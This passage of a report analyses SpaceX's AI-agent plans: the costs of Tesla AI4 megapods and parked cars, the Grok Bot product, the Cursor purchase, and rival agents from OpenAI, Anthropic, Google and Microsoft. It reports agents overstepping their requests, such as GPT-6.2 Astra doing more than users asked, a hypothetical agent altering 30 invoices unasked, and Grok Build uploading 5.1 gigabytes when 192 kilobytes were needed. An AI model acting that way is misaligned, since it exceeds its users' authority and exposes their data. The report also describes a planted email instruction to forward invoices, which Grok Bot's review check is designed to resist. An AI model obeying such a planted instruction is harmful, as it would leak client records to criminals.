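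He called it a "megapod" on that month's earnings call, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It is a large container full of paired computers. Each pair has an AI4 and an x86 machine, the ordinary kind of computer that runs most office software. The emulator needs both because the AI4 runs the model, while the x86 machine runs the billing program that the model operates.

Electrek (2026) described the megapod as a complete building block for AI data centres and warned that Nvidia already dominates that market. Nvidia's dominance matters much less if Tesla fills the megapods with its own agents than if it wants to sell them to other AI companies. Tesla has some experience of using AI4 outside cars. According to AlphaStreet, Musk said on Tesla's October 2025 earnings call that its data centres trained models on a combination of AI4 and Nvidia hardware.

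If each pair of computers drew 300 watts, a million pairs would need 300 megawatts, or about 4% of the stations' seven gigawatts. But Tesla installed that power to charge cars, and drivers may need all of it at some stations on a busy holiday afternoon. The megapods there would then have to slow down or run on batteries.

### The hourly cost of one emulator

A simple formula gives the cost of running one emulator for an hour:

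*C* = (*P* / *H* + *W* × *E*) / *n* + *k* × *g*

The part in brackets is the cost of running one AI4 for an hour, and *n* is the number of emulators that share it. The last part is the emulator's hourly cost for Grok, which is the number of calls it makes per hour (*k*) times the price of each call (*g*). Of the values below, only the price of AI4 comes from Musk, and the rest are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
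|---|---|---|
| *P*, price of AI4 | $650 | Musk's figure, from Electrek |
| *H*, useful hours | 20,000 | Assumed, a little over two years of constant work |
| *W*, power | 0.2 kilowatts | Assumed |
| *E*, electricity price | $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | Assumed |
| *n*, emulators per AI4 | 1 | Assumed |
| *g*, price of a Grok call | $0.02 | Assumed |

The chip costs 3.25 cents an hour and its electricity another 3 cents, for a total of 6.25 cents. If two emulators could share one AI4, each would cost about 3 cents. Tesla plans to double the memory to 32 gigabytes per chip in 2027, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The extra memory might make sharing easier.

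Grok's share of the cost depends on how often the fast model calls it. Musk said the physical Optimus robot could probably work for several hours without oversight, and that Grok would deal with it about as often as a manager deals with staff. If an office agent called Grok five times an hour, the calls would cost 10 cents an hour. However, the invoice correction in the previous section needed three decisions from Grok in 28 seconds. An agent that corrected invoices continuously at that rate would make 386 calls an hour, at an hourly cost of $7.71.

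The table below compares these two cases with a rival agent and an office worker. The rival uses the screenshot loop, calling a large model every three seconds at the same two cents a call. The worker's $35 is an assumed cost to the employer, including taxes and benefits.

| Worker | Calls per hour | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator that rarely needs Grok | 5 | $0.16 |
| Emulator that corrects invoices | 386 | $7.78 |
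| Rival screenshot agent | 1,200 | $24.00 |
| Office worker | None | $35.00 |

With these numbers, Grok costs more than the AI4 and its electricity once the agent calls it four times an hour. For the agent that corrects invoices, Grok accounts for 99% of the bill, and a free AI4 would save only six cents. The total cost therefore depends less on the cheap chip that Musk emphasises than on how much the fast model can do without Grok. Teslarati describes the design as minimising the use of expensive Nvidia hardware, which the formula shows is necessary to keep costs down.

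SpaceX might pay much less than two cents for a call to its own model. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each H100's worth of computing, the price of 50 AI4s. Spread over 20,000 hours, that is $1.61 an hour before electricity. If a million emulators used a tenth of the site, nine would share each H100's worth. Grok's hardware would then cost 18 cents an hour per emulator, still almost three times as much as an AI4 and its electricity.

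The formula leaves out the x86 computer, the container, software licences, supervision and the cost of mistakes. If a $35-an-hour employee spent six minutes checking each hour of the emulator's work, supervision would add $3.50 an hour, or 56 times the cost of running the AI4.

An agent may also do more or less work in an hour than a person. If the screenshot agent worked half as fast as the office worker, an hour of the worker's output would cost $48 instead of $35. An emulator that cost $7.78 an hour and worked twice as fast as a person would do the same work for $3.89.

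### Parked cars

On the October 2025 earnings call, Musk raised the idea of using parked cars. He wondered whether AI5, the chip that follows AI4, might be too intelligent for a car, which "might get bored". He suggested that such cars could form a "giant distributed inference fleet", which would run AI models for other purposes while their owners weren't driving. He calculated that 100 million cars with a kilowatt of computing each would provide 100 gigawatts. That is more than 100 times the power of Colossus 2's computing equipment.

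Ghori said in January that there were four million Teslas in North America, that many sat unused for most of the day, and that xAI could lease computing time from their owners. In his post of 12 March, Musk wrote that Digital Optimus worked in every car with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving". According to Teslarati, he expected users to have it by about September, but it had not been released by the end of that month.

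Tesla is a long way from having the 100 million cars that 100 gigawatts would require at one kilowatt each. It had delivered just over 10 million by October 2026 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). It delivered 486,532 in the third quarter, and at that rate the next 90 million would take 46 years. The kilowatt per car is doubtful too. Musk was talking about cars with AI5, but in November 2026 he said that AI5 would go to the Optimus robot and "cars will remain at AI4" (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). At 0.2 kilowatts each, 10 million cars would provide two gigawatts, though many of the older ones don't have AI4.

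Musk did not mention parked cars on the first-quarter 2026 earnings call, and in his opening remarks in July he talked about megapods instead. He may not have dropped the idea of using cars, but megapods avoid most of its difficulties.

The proposal's best feature is that the car already has power and cooling. Ten hours of work a night at 0.2 kilowatts would use two kilowatt-hours, less than 3% of a 75-kilowatt-hour battery, and recharging would cost the owner about 30 cents. Actual energy use and cost would be higher because the car would also have to run its cooling and other electronics. The work would also wear out the computer that drives the car.

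The **connection speed** a car would need depends on where the office programs run, which Musk hasn't explained. If they run in a data centre, the car has to receive live video of the screen. At five megabits a second, the video would use 22.5 gigabytes in a ten-hour night, which most home broadband could handle but which could be expensive over a mobile network. Sending the video and returning the clicks might add 80 milliseconds to each reaction, which would hardly matter for processing invoices. A car in an underground garage might have no signal.

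**Client data** is a harder problem. Suppose the accounting-software firm used parked cars to prepare its customers' payrolls. Encryption could protect the names and salaries on the way to each car, but the AI4 would have to process them in readable form, and the car's owner or a thief could have physical access to the computer all night. Special hardware can make it difficult to read data from a working chip, but the firm would still have to persuade its customers to let strangers' cars handle their payrolls. A locked megapod isn't perfectly safe either, though Tesla controls who can open it.

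Owners would have to **consent** to the electricity use, the wear and the kind of work their cars did. Payment might persuade them, but a dedicated AI4 costs only 3.25 cents an hour on the assumptions above, which weakens the case for borrowing owners' chips and gives SpaceX little reason to pay much more than that on top of the electricity. At that rate, an owner whose car worked ten hours a night for a year would earn $119.

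A shortage of chips would change this calculation. On the first-quarter call, Musk said he couldn't see a way to get enough AI chips in the long run without making them. If Tesla couldn't buy a million more AI4s, those already in cars would be worth more than they originally cost. Tesla might then be able to afford better security and larger payments to owners.

**Availability** would limit the fleet even then. Suppose half of the four million North American Teslas have AI4, a fifth of their owners agree, and 60% of those cars are parked and connected at a given moment. That leaves 240,000 cars, and each would have to run more than four emulators for the fleet to reach a million. Owners also drive away without warning, so the system would need to save each agent's progress and move it to another machine without letting two agents send the same payment. Such a fleet might suit closing monthly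 accounts overnight, but it would not suit answering customers' calls. Tesla also wants its customers' cars to work as robotaxis, which would leave them parked for less of the day.

Musk's promise that a car could do office work "for you" may mean that the agent would work for the car's owner. That would be simpler than Ghori's leasing plan, because no stranger would handle the data and nobody would have to negotiate a payment. An accountant could have her car sort receipts overnight, then check the results herself in the morning. She might still prefer a $650 AI4 in a box under her desk, which would also be available while she was driving.

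## Grok Bot and the purchase of Cursor

SpaceX's AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than nine times its first-quarter revenue, without a Macrohard product. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to leases of computing power, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. The total therefore includes rent from competitors and doesn't show how much customers paid for agents.

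The business also sold other software. According to a list of announcements by SpaceXSI (2026), it released a coding agent called Grok Build in May and added Grok to Microsoft's PowerPoint, Word, Excel and Outlook over the next two months. It was selling these add-ins, which require Microsoft's programs, less than a year after Musk proposed to simulate Microsoft.

In July Grok Build also became able to divide a task among hundreds of agents and verify the results. This resembles what Musk had described in July 2025, but Grok Build is a tool for programmers. Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI released in beta on 11 August, is closer to Macrohard because it handles office work as well as code.

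### How Grok Bot works

A user sets up one or more agents, which SpaceXAI calls Bots, and messages them as if they were colleagues. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes Bots that sign in to programs the user already has, work around the clock and come back only when something needs approval.

The Bots work on a computer in the cloud, so they can carry on after the user shuts the laptop. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes each Bot as having its own computer, but the manual, SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, says that all of a user's Bots share one. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* explains that each Bot has its own screen on that computer, which lets several work at once. A Bot uses a direct connection to a program where one exists and operates the screen everywhere else. Macrohard's engineers started with operating the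 screen. For jobs such as refunding 400 customers, it is better to use a direct connection first, as Grok Bot does.

When a Bot needs to sign in, it looks for a saved login in a store called Vault, then in a password manager, and otherwise asks the user to fill in a secure form. The software enters the password without showing it to the model. However, when the user is chatting with it in the app, a Bot can read a saved payment card's number and security code, and it can pay without asking each time. For steps that only a person can complete, such as a passkey, the user takes control of the Bot's screen and then hands it back.

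Each Bot has a separate memory of conversations and corrections. A user can also show it a job once, and it will save the steps as a routine that runs on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new fault report. SpaceXAI kept the memories separate so that a legal Bot wouldn't have to search through years of financial records. But the separation offers no security, because every Bot can access the files and logins on the shared computer. If a manager at the accounting-software firm signs a payroll Bot in to the bank, the same manager's marketing Bot can also use that session.

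People who created several Bots sometimes made one a "chief of staff" to direct the rest. SpaceXAI's designers considered dashboards and assignment boards for this purpose but decided that these would give the user more coordinating to do. An account can hold about 50 Bots, and a group chat can include six.

Before a Bot acts, a check called Auto Review decides whether the Bot may go ahead or must ask the user for approval. If approval is needed, the user gets a card showing the proposed action and can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. Users can also write rules, and a rule that requires approval overrides one that waives it. Auto Review doesn't treat text in an email or on a web page as a request from the user. This matters because a message the Bot reads could contain a criminal's hidden instruction to forward all invoices.

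Auto Review also relies on a model, so it can make mistakes. SpaceXAI warns administrators that the feature "does not review every side effect", such as memory writes. A Bot could therefore save last year's tax rate to memory without any check, and the user couldn't catch the error until the Bot tried to use that rate.

### A bug passed between two Bots

SpaceXAI gives an example from its own engineering work in which one Bot reproduces a bug in a product's interface, files a ticket and hands the repair to a debugging Bot. The company describes the job in only one sentence, but Grok Bot's documented features show how it could run. Suppose the accounting firm's payroll page fails whenever a new employee has no middle name.

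1. A customer's complaint becomes a ticket, which triggers the first Bot's routine.
2. The Bot opens a test copy of the payroll program in its browser, adds an employee without a middle name and clicks Save. An error appears. It tries again with a middle name, and the save works.
3. It writes these steps in the ticket and messages the debugging Bot.
4. The debugging Bot finds the code that expects a middle name, changes it and runs the tests. It can also delegate the coding to an agent on a separate computer, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*.
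5. The first Bot repeats its test. If the firm has a rule that people must approve changes to the live program, an engineer gets a card. Because a routine started the work, the card expires after 30 minutes, and without an answer the fix doesn't go out.

This is a small version of the cycle in Musk's July 2025 post. But this kind of fault is unusually well suited to agents, because everyone agrees that the Save button should work. If the customer had complained that the page was confusing, the Bots would have had no clear way to tell when they had fixed it.

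### How close it comes to Macrohard

Grok Bot has several parts that Macrohard needed. Its agents operate ordinary programs, specialise in different jobs and can report to another agent. Groktimus is supposed to work in real time, but SpaceXAI doesn't promise that Grok Bot's agents do.

The bigger difference is that SpaceXAI sells the Bots as teammates for a company's existing staff. A Bot "has no identity of its own", according to SpaceXAI, and can't have more access than the person who signed it in. An accountant's Bot can send whatever the accountant may send, but its authority comes from her, and she will have to explain any mistake. This arrangement works for jobs that need a responsible person, but only because the company still employs one.

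A company may still need fewer people. The best example so far is customer support, where Musk wanted human emulators to start. SpaceXSI (2026) reports that its support team, combined with Cursor's, received 175% more tickets but hired nobody, and that it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". It resolved some tickets for as little as 20 to 30 cents each, compared with $1 to $4 for the usual AI support tools. At first, the Bot could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it made.

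The figure of 200 is a guess, made by the company that sells Grok Bot, about how many more people the department would have needed without it. If each employee's workload had stayed the same, needing 200 more people to handle 175% more tickets would imply an existing team of about 114, which is plausible for a business of this size. The reported cost per ticket is the lowest, not the average. Even if the guess is right, the Bots took on the department's additional work and the existing staff stayed.

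*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) reports that on 18 September a Bot cleared 204 tickets about the same incident in roughly ten minutes, after a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. Answering them one by one would have taken hours. Ten minutes allows about three seconds per ticket, so the engineer probably checked the group and the planned reply rather than reading every complaint. That is reasonable when one fault has affected everyone, but it would be risky for 204 different payroll questions.

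### Who built it

SpaceXAI says that Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and "took off across the company". *How we built Grok Bot in a month*, from Lenny's Newsletter, gives a fuller history through an interview with Roman Ugarte, who helped build Grok Bot and had led growth at Cursor. A small, isolated team built a working internal product in four weeks and launched it publicly three weeks later. The team chose to build a new product instead of adding one to Cursor.

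Outsiders suspected that Cursor deserved more of the credit. In *Grok Bot*, Tsai (2026) quotes Kun Chen, who was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built Grok Bot and that it was renamed after the acquisition. The timing doesn't quite fit, since Grok Bot came out three days before the purchase closed. But Chen seems to be right about Cursor's importance. Users sign in with Cursor accounts, the Bots run only on computers that Cursor hosts, and at least one of the main builders came from Cursor. In *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, 龙 calls Grok Bot a joint development, which is probably the fairest description.

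There is no public evidence that Grok Bot came from the Macrohard division. Its first line of code was written seven weeks before the launch, in late June, more than three months after the division stalled. People who had worked on Macrohard could still have contributed ideas or code, but neither company's launch post mentions this.

### The $60 billion purchase

Cursor makes an AI-assisted code editor, which xAI's staff had used. xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor in March. In April, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the company.

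SpaceX signed the final agreement to buy Cursor with shares on 16 June, according to Webull (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August, and The Signal calls it the biggest acquisition of a start-up ever. The price was $60 billion, almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for xAI. Ugarte had seen Cursor grow from 15 people to more than 1,000, so the price came to up to $60 million per employee.

*Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarises an account by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, of Musk's first meeting with all of Cursor's staff. Musk reportedly gave two reasons for the purchase. The first was that xAI had fallen behind while Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets, and he wasn't used to losing. The second was that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. The second reason is odd, because building an uncontrollable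 technology first wouldn't make it controllable.

The two companies had been working together for months by then. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, reports that they delayed their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July to make it more efficient, and that an internal memo compared it with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI trained it on the same computing capacity that it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, and might eventually have to choose between using that capacity for its own models and leasing it out. Cursor also reportedly supplied trillions of tokens (pieces of text) of coding data for the next version, Grok 4.6 (The News International, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX AI team to build a company live*, 2026).

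The purchase is in tension with the argument for Macrohard. Cursor's output is digital and its staff work at computers, so it is the kind of company that Musk said AI could emulate. SpaceXAI also had a competing product, Grok Build. Yet SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which came with customers, coding data and experienced engineers that a copy of the program would have lacked.

Musk could reply that his emulator wasn't ready and that Cursor's data would help him build it. That would be fair, since he never said that Macrohard could copy a company in 2026. But it means that SpaceX, which knew more about Macrohard than any outsider, wasn't willing to wait for it. The purchase also didn't secure all of Cursor's staff. Pearl cites The Information's finding that 45 people had left Cursor since April, although hiring had increased its headcount overall.

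### Grok Bot Galaxy

On 15 September SpaceXAI began Grok Bot Galaxy, a three-day live event in San Francisco that was much closer to Macrohard's original promise. Three of its staff, Matt Palmer, Lauren Tan and Roshan Sadanani, set out to build a company, starting from a blank whiteboard. The News International described Grok Bot as their only employee. The first day covered product decisions and engineering, the second sales and customer support, and the third marketing and looking after customers after a purchase.

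SpaceXAI itself made a more modest promise. "We'll use Grok Bot for every part of the build," the team said, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026). The team could do that and still make the important decisions itself. For example, a person who asks a Bot for ten product ideas, rejects nine and rewrites the tenth has used it for product development but has chosen the product herself.

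What the three built is unclear. SpaceXAI's page about the event, *Grok Bot Galaxy*, offers recordings of "live demos and hands-on build sessions" but doesn't mention a finished company, a paying customer or revenue. It also doesn't record when the staff corrected the Bots or took over from them. The page doesn't show that outside customers could use the product, which Basenor, a Tesla accessories retailer that also publishes news, had said before the event would be the test.

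Three days would have been too short for a proper test in any case. A new firm might sign up a few curious viewers in an afternoon, but it would need months to learn whether they renewed or whether its accounts were accurate. On the last day, SpaceXAI offered a free month of Grok Bot, worth $200, to new users who were active in the livestream's chat. The event was at least partly a sales promotion, and it may have been an effective one.

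### Using Claude and other outside models

On 7 October 2026 Musk announced that Grok Bot would no longer depend only on his company's own models, but would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". This would include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney for images and Suno for music. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, notes that Musk didn't specify which tasks would go to which model.

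This is good for customers, who want the invoice to be right and rarely care which model prepared it. Cursor already took a similar approach by giving its users access to Anthropic's models. But the approach weakens one of the ways SpaceX might profit from agents. If Claude does the hardest work, Anthropic collects part of the price, and SpaceX's contribution is the harness around the model, with its cloud computer, memory, logins and approvals. A competitor could build a similar harness and buy access to the same model.

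The decision also gives Anthropic some power over Grok Bot, which it could in principle cut off as it did xAI's staff in January. But it would have to be careful, because it rents computing capacity from SpaceX.

### Prices, privacy and early users

SpaceXAI first limited Grok Bot to three expensive subscriptions, then opened it to cheaper plans on 26 August and to large companies on 3 September. In October it combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium in one plan. By November, Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, was warning buyers about a "jumble" of plans. In September, Basenor put the price at up to $200 a month, or $120 per person for companies. Even the higher price is less than six hours' pay for the $35-an-hour office worker in the previous section, though a person still has to assign the Bot's work and check it.

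Some experienced users were enthusiastic. Claire Vo, who hosts a show about using AI, had relied on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *Practical Grok Bot Agents and Workflows That Replaced OpenClaw* (Vo, 2026) describes how she moved everything to nine Bots, including one that manages six inboxes and another that looks for clothes on sale. *Two Paragraphs, Ten AI Teammates, Zero Code* (Lema, 2026) describes how Lema set up ten Bots in a weekend from a phone, starting each with two paragraphs of instructions. The Bots were soon passing work to one another, and only the one acting as chief of staff reported to him. These accounts show that one person can direct a small team of agents without programming, but neither Vo nor Lema was trying to run a company without people.

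In a post archived by The Code, a SpaceXAI engineer wrote that a colleague had shipped more than 2,000 code changes in a month, or about 67 a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 11 hours a day, so either most of the changes were tiny or agents also did much of the checking. The same engineer described Grok Bot more modestly, comparing it to "a highly capable engineering intern".

The company's advice and its advertising also differ on supervision. The manual advises users to require approval for purchases, deletions and outgoing messages. In the launch post, a salesman called Bennett says he is two to three times more efficient because Grok Bot works "without me verifying and reviewing". He may well be right about the time he saves, but without reviewing the work he wouldn't know how many mistakes it contained.

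In July, Grok Build had already damaged trust in how SpaceXAI handles data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test, the agent uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a coding task that needed only 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Grok Bot is a separate product, but it can reach more kinds of private information, including email and bank accounts. Companies that want to keep such data on their own machines can't use Grok Bot, because SpaceXAI doesn't let customers host the Bots' computers themselves.

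Tsai, a software developer, wrote in September that he didn't trust xAI with his data but expected most people to accept the risk to get results. Constantin cites a Business Insider report on people who deleted their personal agents over privacy worries. One man in the report said he still used Grok Bot but hadn't connected it to his email. This keeps his messages private but rules out much of the work that SpaceXAI advertises, such as processing invoices that arrive in an inbox.

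## Competition with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

When Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025, xAI's two obvious markets, chatbots and coding tools, were crowded. Grok had to win users from ChatGPT, and a person can switch chatbots in minutes. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were already on sale to programmers. An agent that could do every job in a company would have given xAI a product its rivals didn't have.

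The gap in programming hurt xAI more. Employers usually pay for coding agents, which can work for hours, while a chatbot may spend a few seconds on a question. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) described Codex and Claude Code as established and popular by February 2026, when Macrohard was only getting its own division. Even xAI's programmers often used Claude, according to a Bloomberg report that Pearl cites. xAI had also tried "companions", chatbot characters for people to talk to, but they attracted less use than it expected, which reportedly frustrated Musk.

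Musk gave two very different accounts of Grok's competitive position in August 2026. On 12 August he called Grok 4.6 "Objectively #1", according to *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026). Around 15 August, at the meeting with Cursor's staff described in the previous section, he reportedly said that Grok wasn't the market leader and desperately needed to catch up. He apparently praised Anthropic too.

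His remarks to staff were closer to the truth, though a little too gloomy. SpaceXAI had nearly caught up on one testing company's general index, at least for a while. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported a score of 61 for Grok 4.6, level with OpenAI's best model at the time and one or two points behind Anthropic's. Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 and was cheap to run, at $0.84 per test task.

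### OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work

Codex does most of its work through files and commands. It reads a program's code, edits it and runs the tests, and it can also operate the screen to check that the result works. For office jobs, OpenAI offers ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT for longer professional tasks. The newest models in both are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

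OpenAI's case for computer use is almost the same as Macrohard's. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complaining that the industry had been "bottlenecked" by people writing connections to tools that anyone can already use through the screen. Brockman said that in the company's earliest days, OpenAI's researchers had discussed an agent that worked from pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. So the idea was not unique to Musk, and OpenAI was ahead of xAI in selling a general version to businesses and publishing test results for it.

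According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September model of the same name could fill in forms, update customer records, install software and check that every feature of a website worked. It could also operate programs for designing circuit boards and mechanical parts. These abilities fall some way short of designing a rocket engine, but Pohlen wanted xAI's human emulator to master this kind of engineering software.

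OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that gives agents jobs to do on a computer. The model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If the score is the share of tasks completed, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the time per completed task fell from about 114 minutes to about 55. That is a large improvement in one generation, but more than a quarter of the attempts still failed. OpenAI used only an offline part of the benchmark and simulated the delays.

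Groktimus has appeared in public only in a game, so there is no comparable score to show whether it is ahead or behind.

OpenAI's customers range from individuals on plans costing about $20 a month to large companies, which can also buy the models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Box, which makes software for storing and sharing company documents, was one of the businesses that tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI quotes a Box executive who most valued the model's judgement, especially its refusal to assert conclusions that the documents didn't support. OpenAI chose this testimonial to promote its product, but the quality it describes is one an accountant would care about.

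The November models had a worse reception. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems, but it often misunderstood what users wanted and tended to do more than they had asked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

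That complaint matters a great deal for a would-be digital employee. Suppose someone at the accounting-software firm asks an agent to correct one customer's invoice, and it also changes 30 similar ones without being asked. Even if it made each change skilfully, the firm would have to explain the changes to 30 customers.

### Anthropic's Claude Code and computer use

Claude Code would have been the most familiar rival product to Macrohard's engineers, because they already worked with AI models from a command line. A programmer describes a job, and the agent looks through the code, makes the changes, runs commands and reads the errors. Anthropic sells it to individual programmers and to companies.

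Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, credits Anthropic with pioneering AI that operates a computer through its screen, with a test version in 2024, the year before Musk announced Macrohard. That version used the screenshot loop that xAI later adopted and then abandoned.

Anthropic has a small lead over OpenAI in coding. In September, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Claude Code scored 70 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents when running Claude Fable 5.1, while Codex scored 67 with GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also reports a three-point gap, 167 to 164, on a separate scale from Epoch AI.

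A buyer could reasonably choose either. Codex with GPT-6 Astra matched the slightly older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task, and a company that runs thousands of tasks a day might prefer the saving to three extra points. The November models changed little here, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same on the coding index as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic, whose newest model is Claude Fable 5.2, competes with Musk's business but also rents data centres from it and supplies models to Grok Bot.

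### Google's Gemini agents

Google released a computer-use version of Gemini to developers in October 2025, two months after Musk's announcement. A developer's program sent the model the user's request, a screenshot and a record of recent actions, and the model returned the next click or keystroke. Google had designed it mainly for web browsers, which run much of modern office software but not desktop programs such as an old payroll system.

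Google offered programmers Jules, which works on a copy of their code in the cloud. In November 2025 it added Antigravity, a code editor for directing several agents. An Antigravity agent can write a web page, open it in a browser, test the buttons and fix what doesn't work, which is close to the cycle Musk had outlined in July 2025. Google marketed Antigravity as a tool for developers and did not claim it could replace software companies.

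Google's advantage is that many companies already use its email, documents and cloud services. An agent that can read a customer's message in Gmail and update a spreadsheet in Google Sheets through direct connections needs to operate the screen less often. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led all models on AutomationBench-AA with 78%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which counts the benchmark as office work.

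### Where Grok stands

Artificial Analysis replaced its general index with a new version on 27 October 2026, so later scores aren't comparable with Grok 4.6's 61. The new index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table shows each company's best model on the new index on 27 October and three weeks later.

| Company | 27 October | 17 November |
|---|---|---|
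| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Claude Fable 5.2, first place |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 |
| SpaceX's AI business | Grok, 50 or less | Grok, below 62 |

The figures for Grok are upper limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models in October, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no Grok model that Artificial Analysis had tested can have scored above 50. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra trailed only Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which puts Grok below 62.

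Grok was level with OpenAI in August and at least seven points behind it in October, though the new tests could account for part of the change. These positions can change quickly. Google gained ten points in three weeks by releasing one model, and a new Grok could do the same.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with a larger underlying model than Grok 4.6's, and trained it specifically to work inside Grok Bot (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026).

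| | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (CursorBench 4.0) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| Long command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 38.0% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| Legal work (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Price per million output tokens | $6 | $50 | $20 |

Grok's lead in engineering and law is encouraging for the expert half of the human emulator, although it scored only 19.6% on the legal test. It was furthest behind on long command-line jobs, which are probably the closest of these tests to running a software company's technical work. Claude also beat Grok on CursorBench, a test made by a company SpaceX owns.

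SpaceXAI's main comparison favoured Grok 4.7 by leaving out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 18 days earlier, and using its predecessor instead. SpaceXAI did include the newer model in a chart for GDPval, a test of professional tasks, where Grok 4.7 scored 1,695, GPT-6 Astra 1,542 and Claude Fable 5.1 1,735. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Grok's work to GPT-6 Astra's about 71% of the time and to Claude's about 44% of the time. None of the tests SpaceXAI chose is mainly about operating a computer through the screen, which was supposed to be Macrohard's speciality.

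Price was Grok's clearest advantage over the summer, but that advantage has since shrunk. In August, Grok 4.6 was on Artificial Analysis's cost frontier, meaning no other model was both better and cheaper per task. By 17 November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on it. GPT-6.2 Sol and Grok 4.7 both cost $2 per million input tokens, while output tokens cost $10 per million for GPT-6.2 Sol and $6 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, at least seven points above any Grok result from October.

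An agent with a low price per token may not be cheap to use if it takes many more turns than its competitors or leaves more mistakes for people to correct. On one test, Grok 4.6 needed about 53 turns for a long office task, while Claude Opus 5 needed about 103. At the same price per turn, Grok would have cost about half as much.

### Microsoft, the company in the joke

Microsoft is in a stronger position than Musk's use of it as an example suggests. It sells the office programs that agents operate, and it sells its own agents under the name Copilot. These work mainly inside Microsoft's programs, where they can reach a user's documents, email and calendar directly. Microsoft has also let customers build agents that operate other companies' programs through the screen.

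Microsoft depends less on OpenAI than it did when Musk chose the name Macrohard. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that a revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft released seven of its own models that month, including one for coding. It still sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, so it can earn money from customers who prefer GPT-6 Astra to Copilot.

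Agents threaten the way Microsoft charges. Companies usually pay for office software per employee. If an accounting-software firm replaced 60 of its 100 staff with agents, it would need 60 fewer subscriptions, even if the agents used Excel all day. Microsoft could respond by charging for each agent's account, and a firm with 200 agents might then pay more than it did for 100 people. But customers would have reason to resist, because agents can do many of the same jobs in code without opening Excel.

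Codex, Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot could all reduce the number of people who need an office subscription, even without Macrohard. A company that copied Excel would face the much harder task of persuading customers to move years of spreadsheets to the new product.

Microsoft's executives don't seem to have replied to Macrohard directly. The nearest thing to a reply is an exchange on X on 7 August 2025, two weeks before the announcement. Musk wrote that OpenAI would eat Microsoft alive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that people had been trying to do that for 50 years and that he was looking forward to Grok 5 on Azure. Microsoft had been offering Grok to its cloud customers since May.

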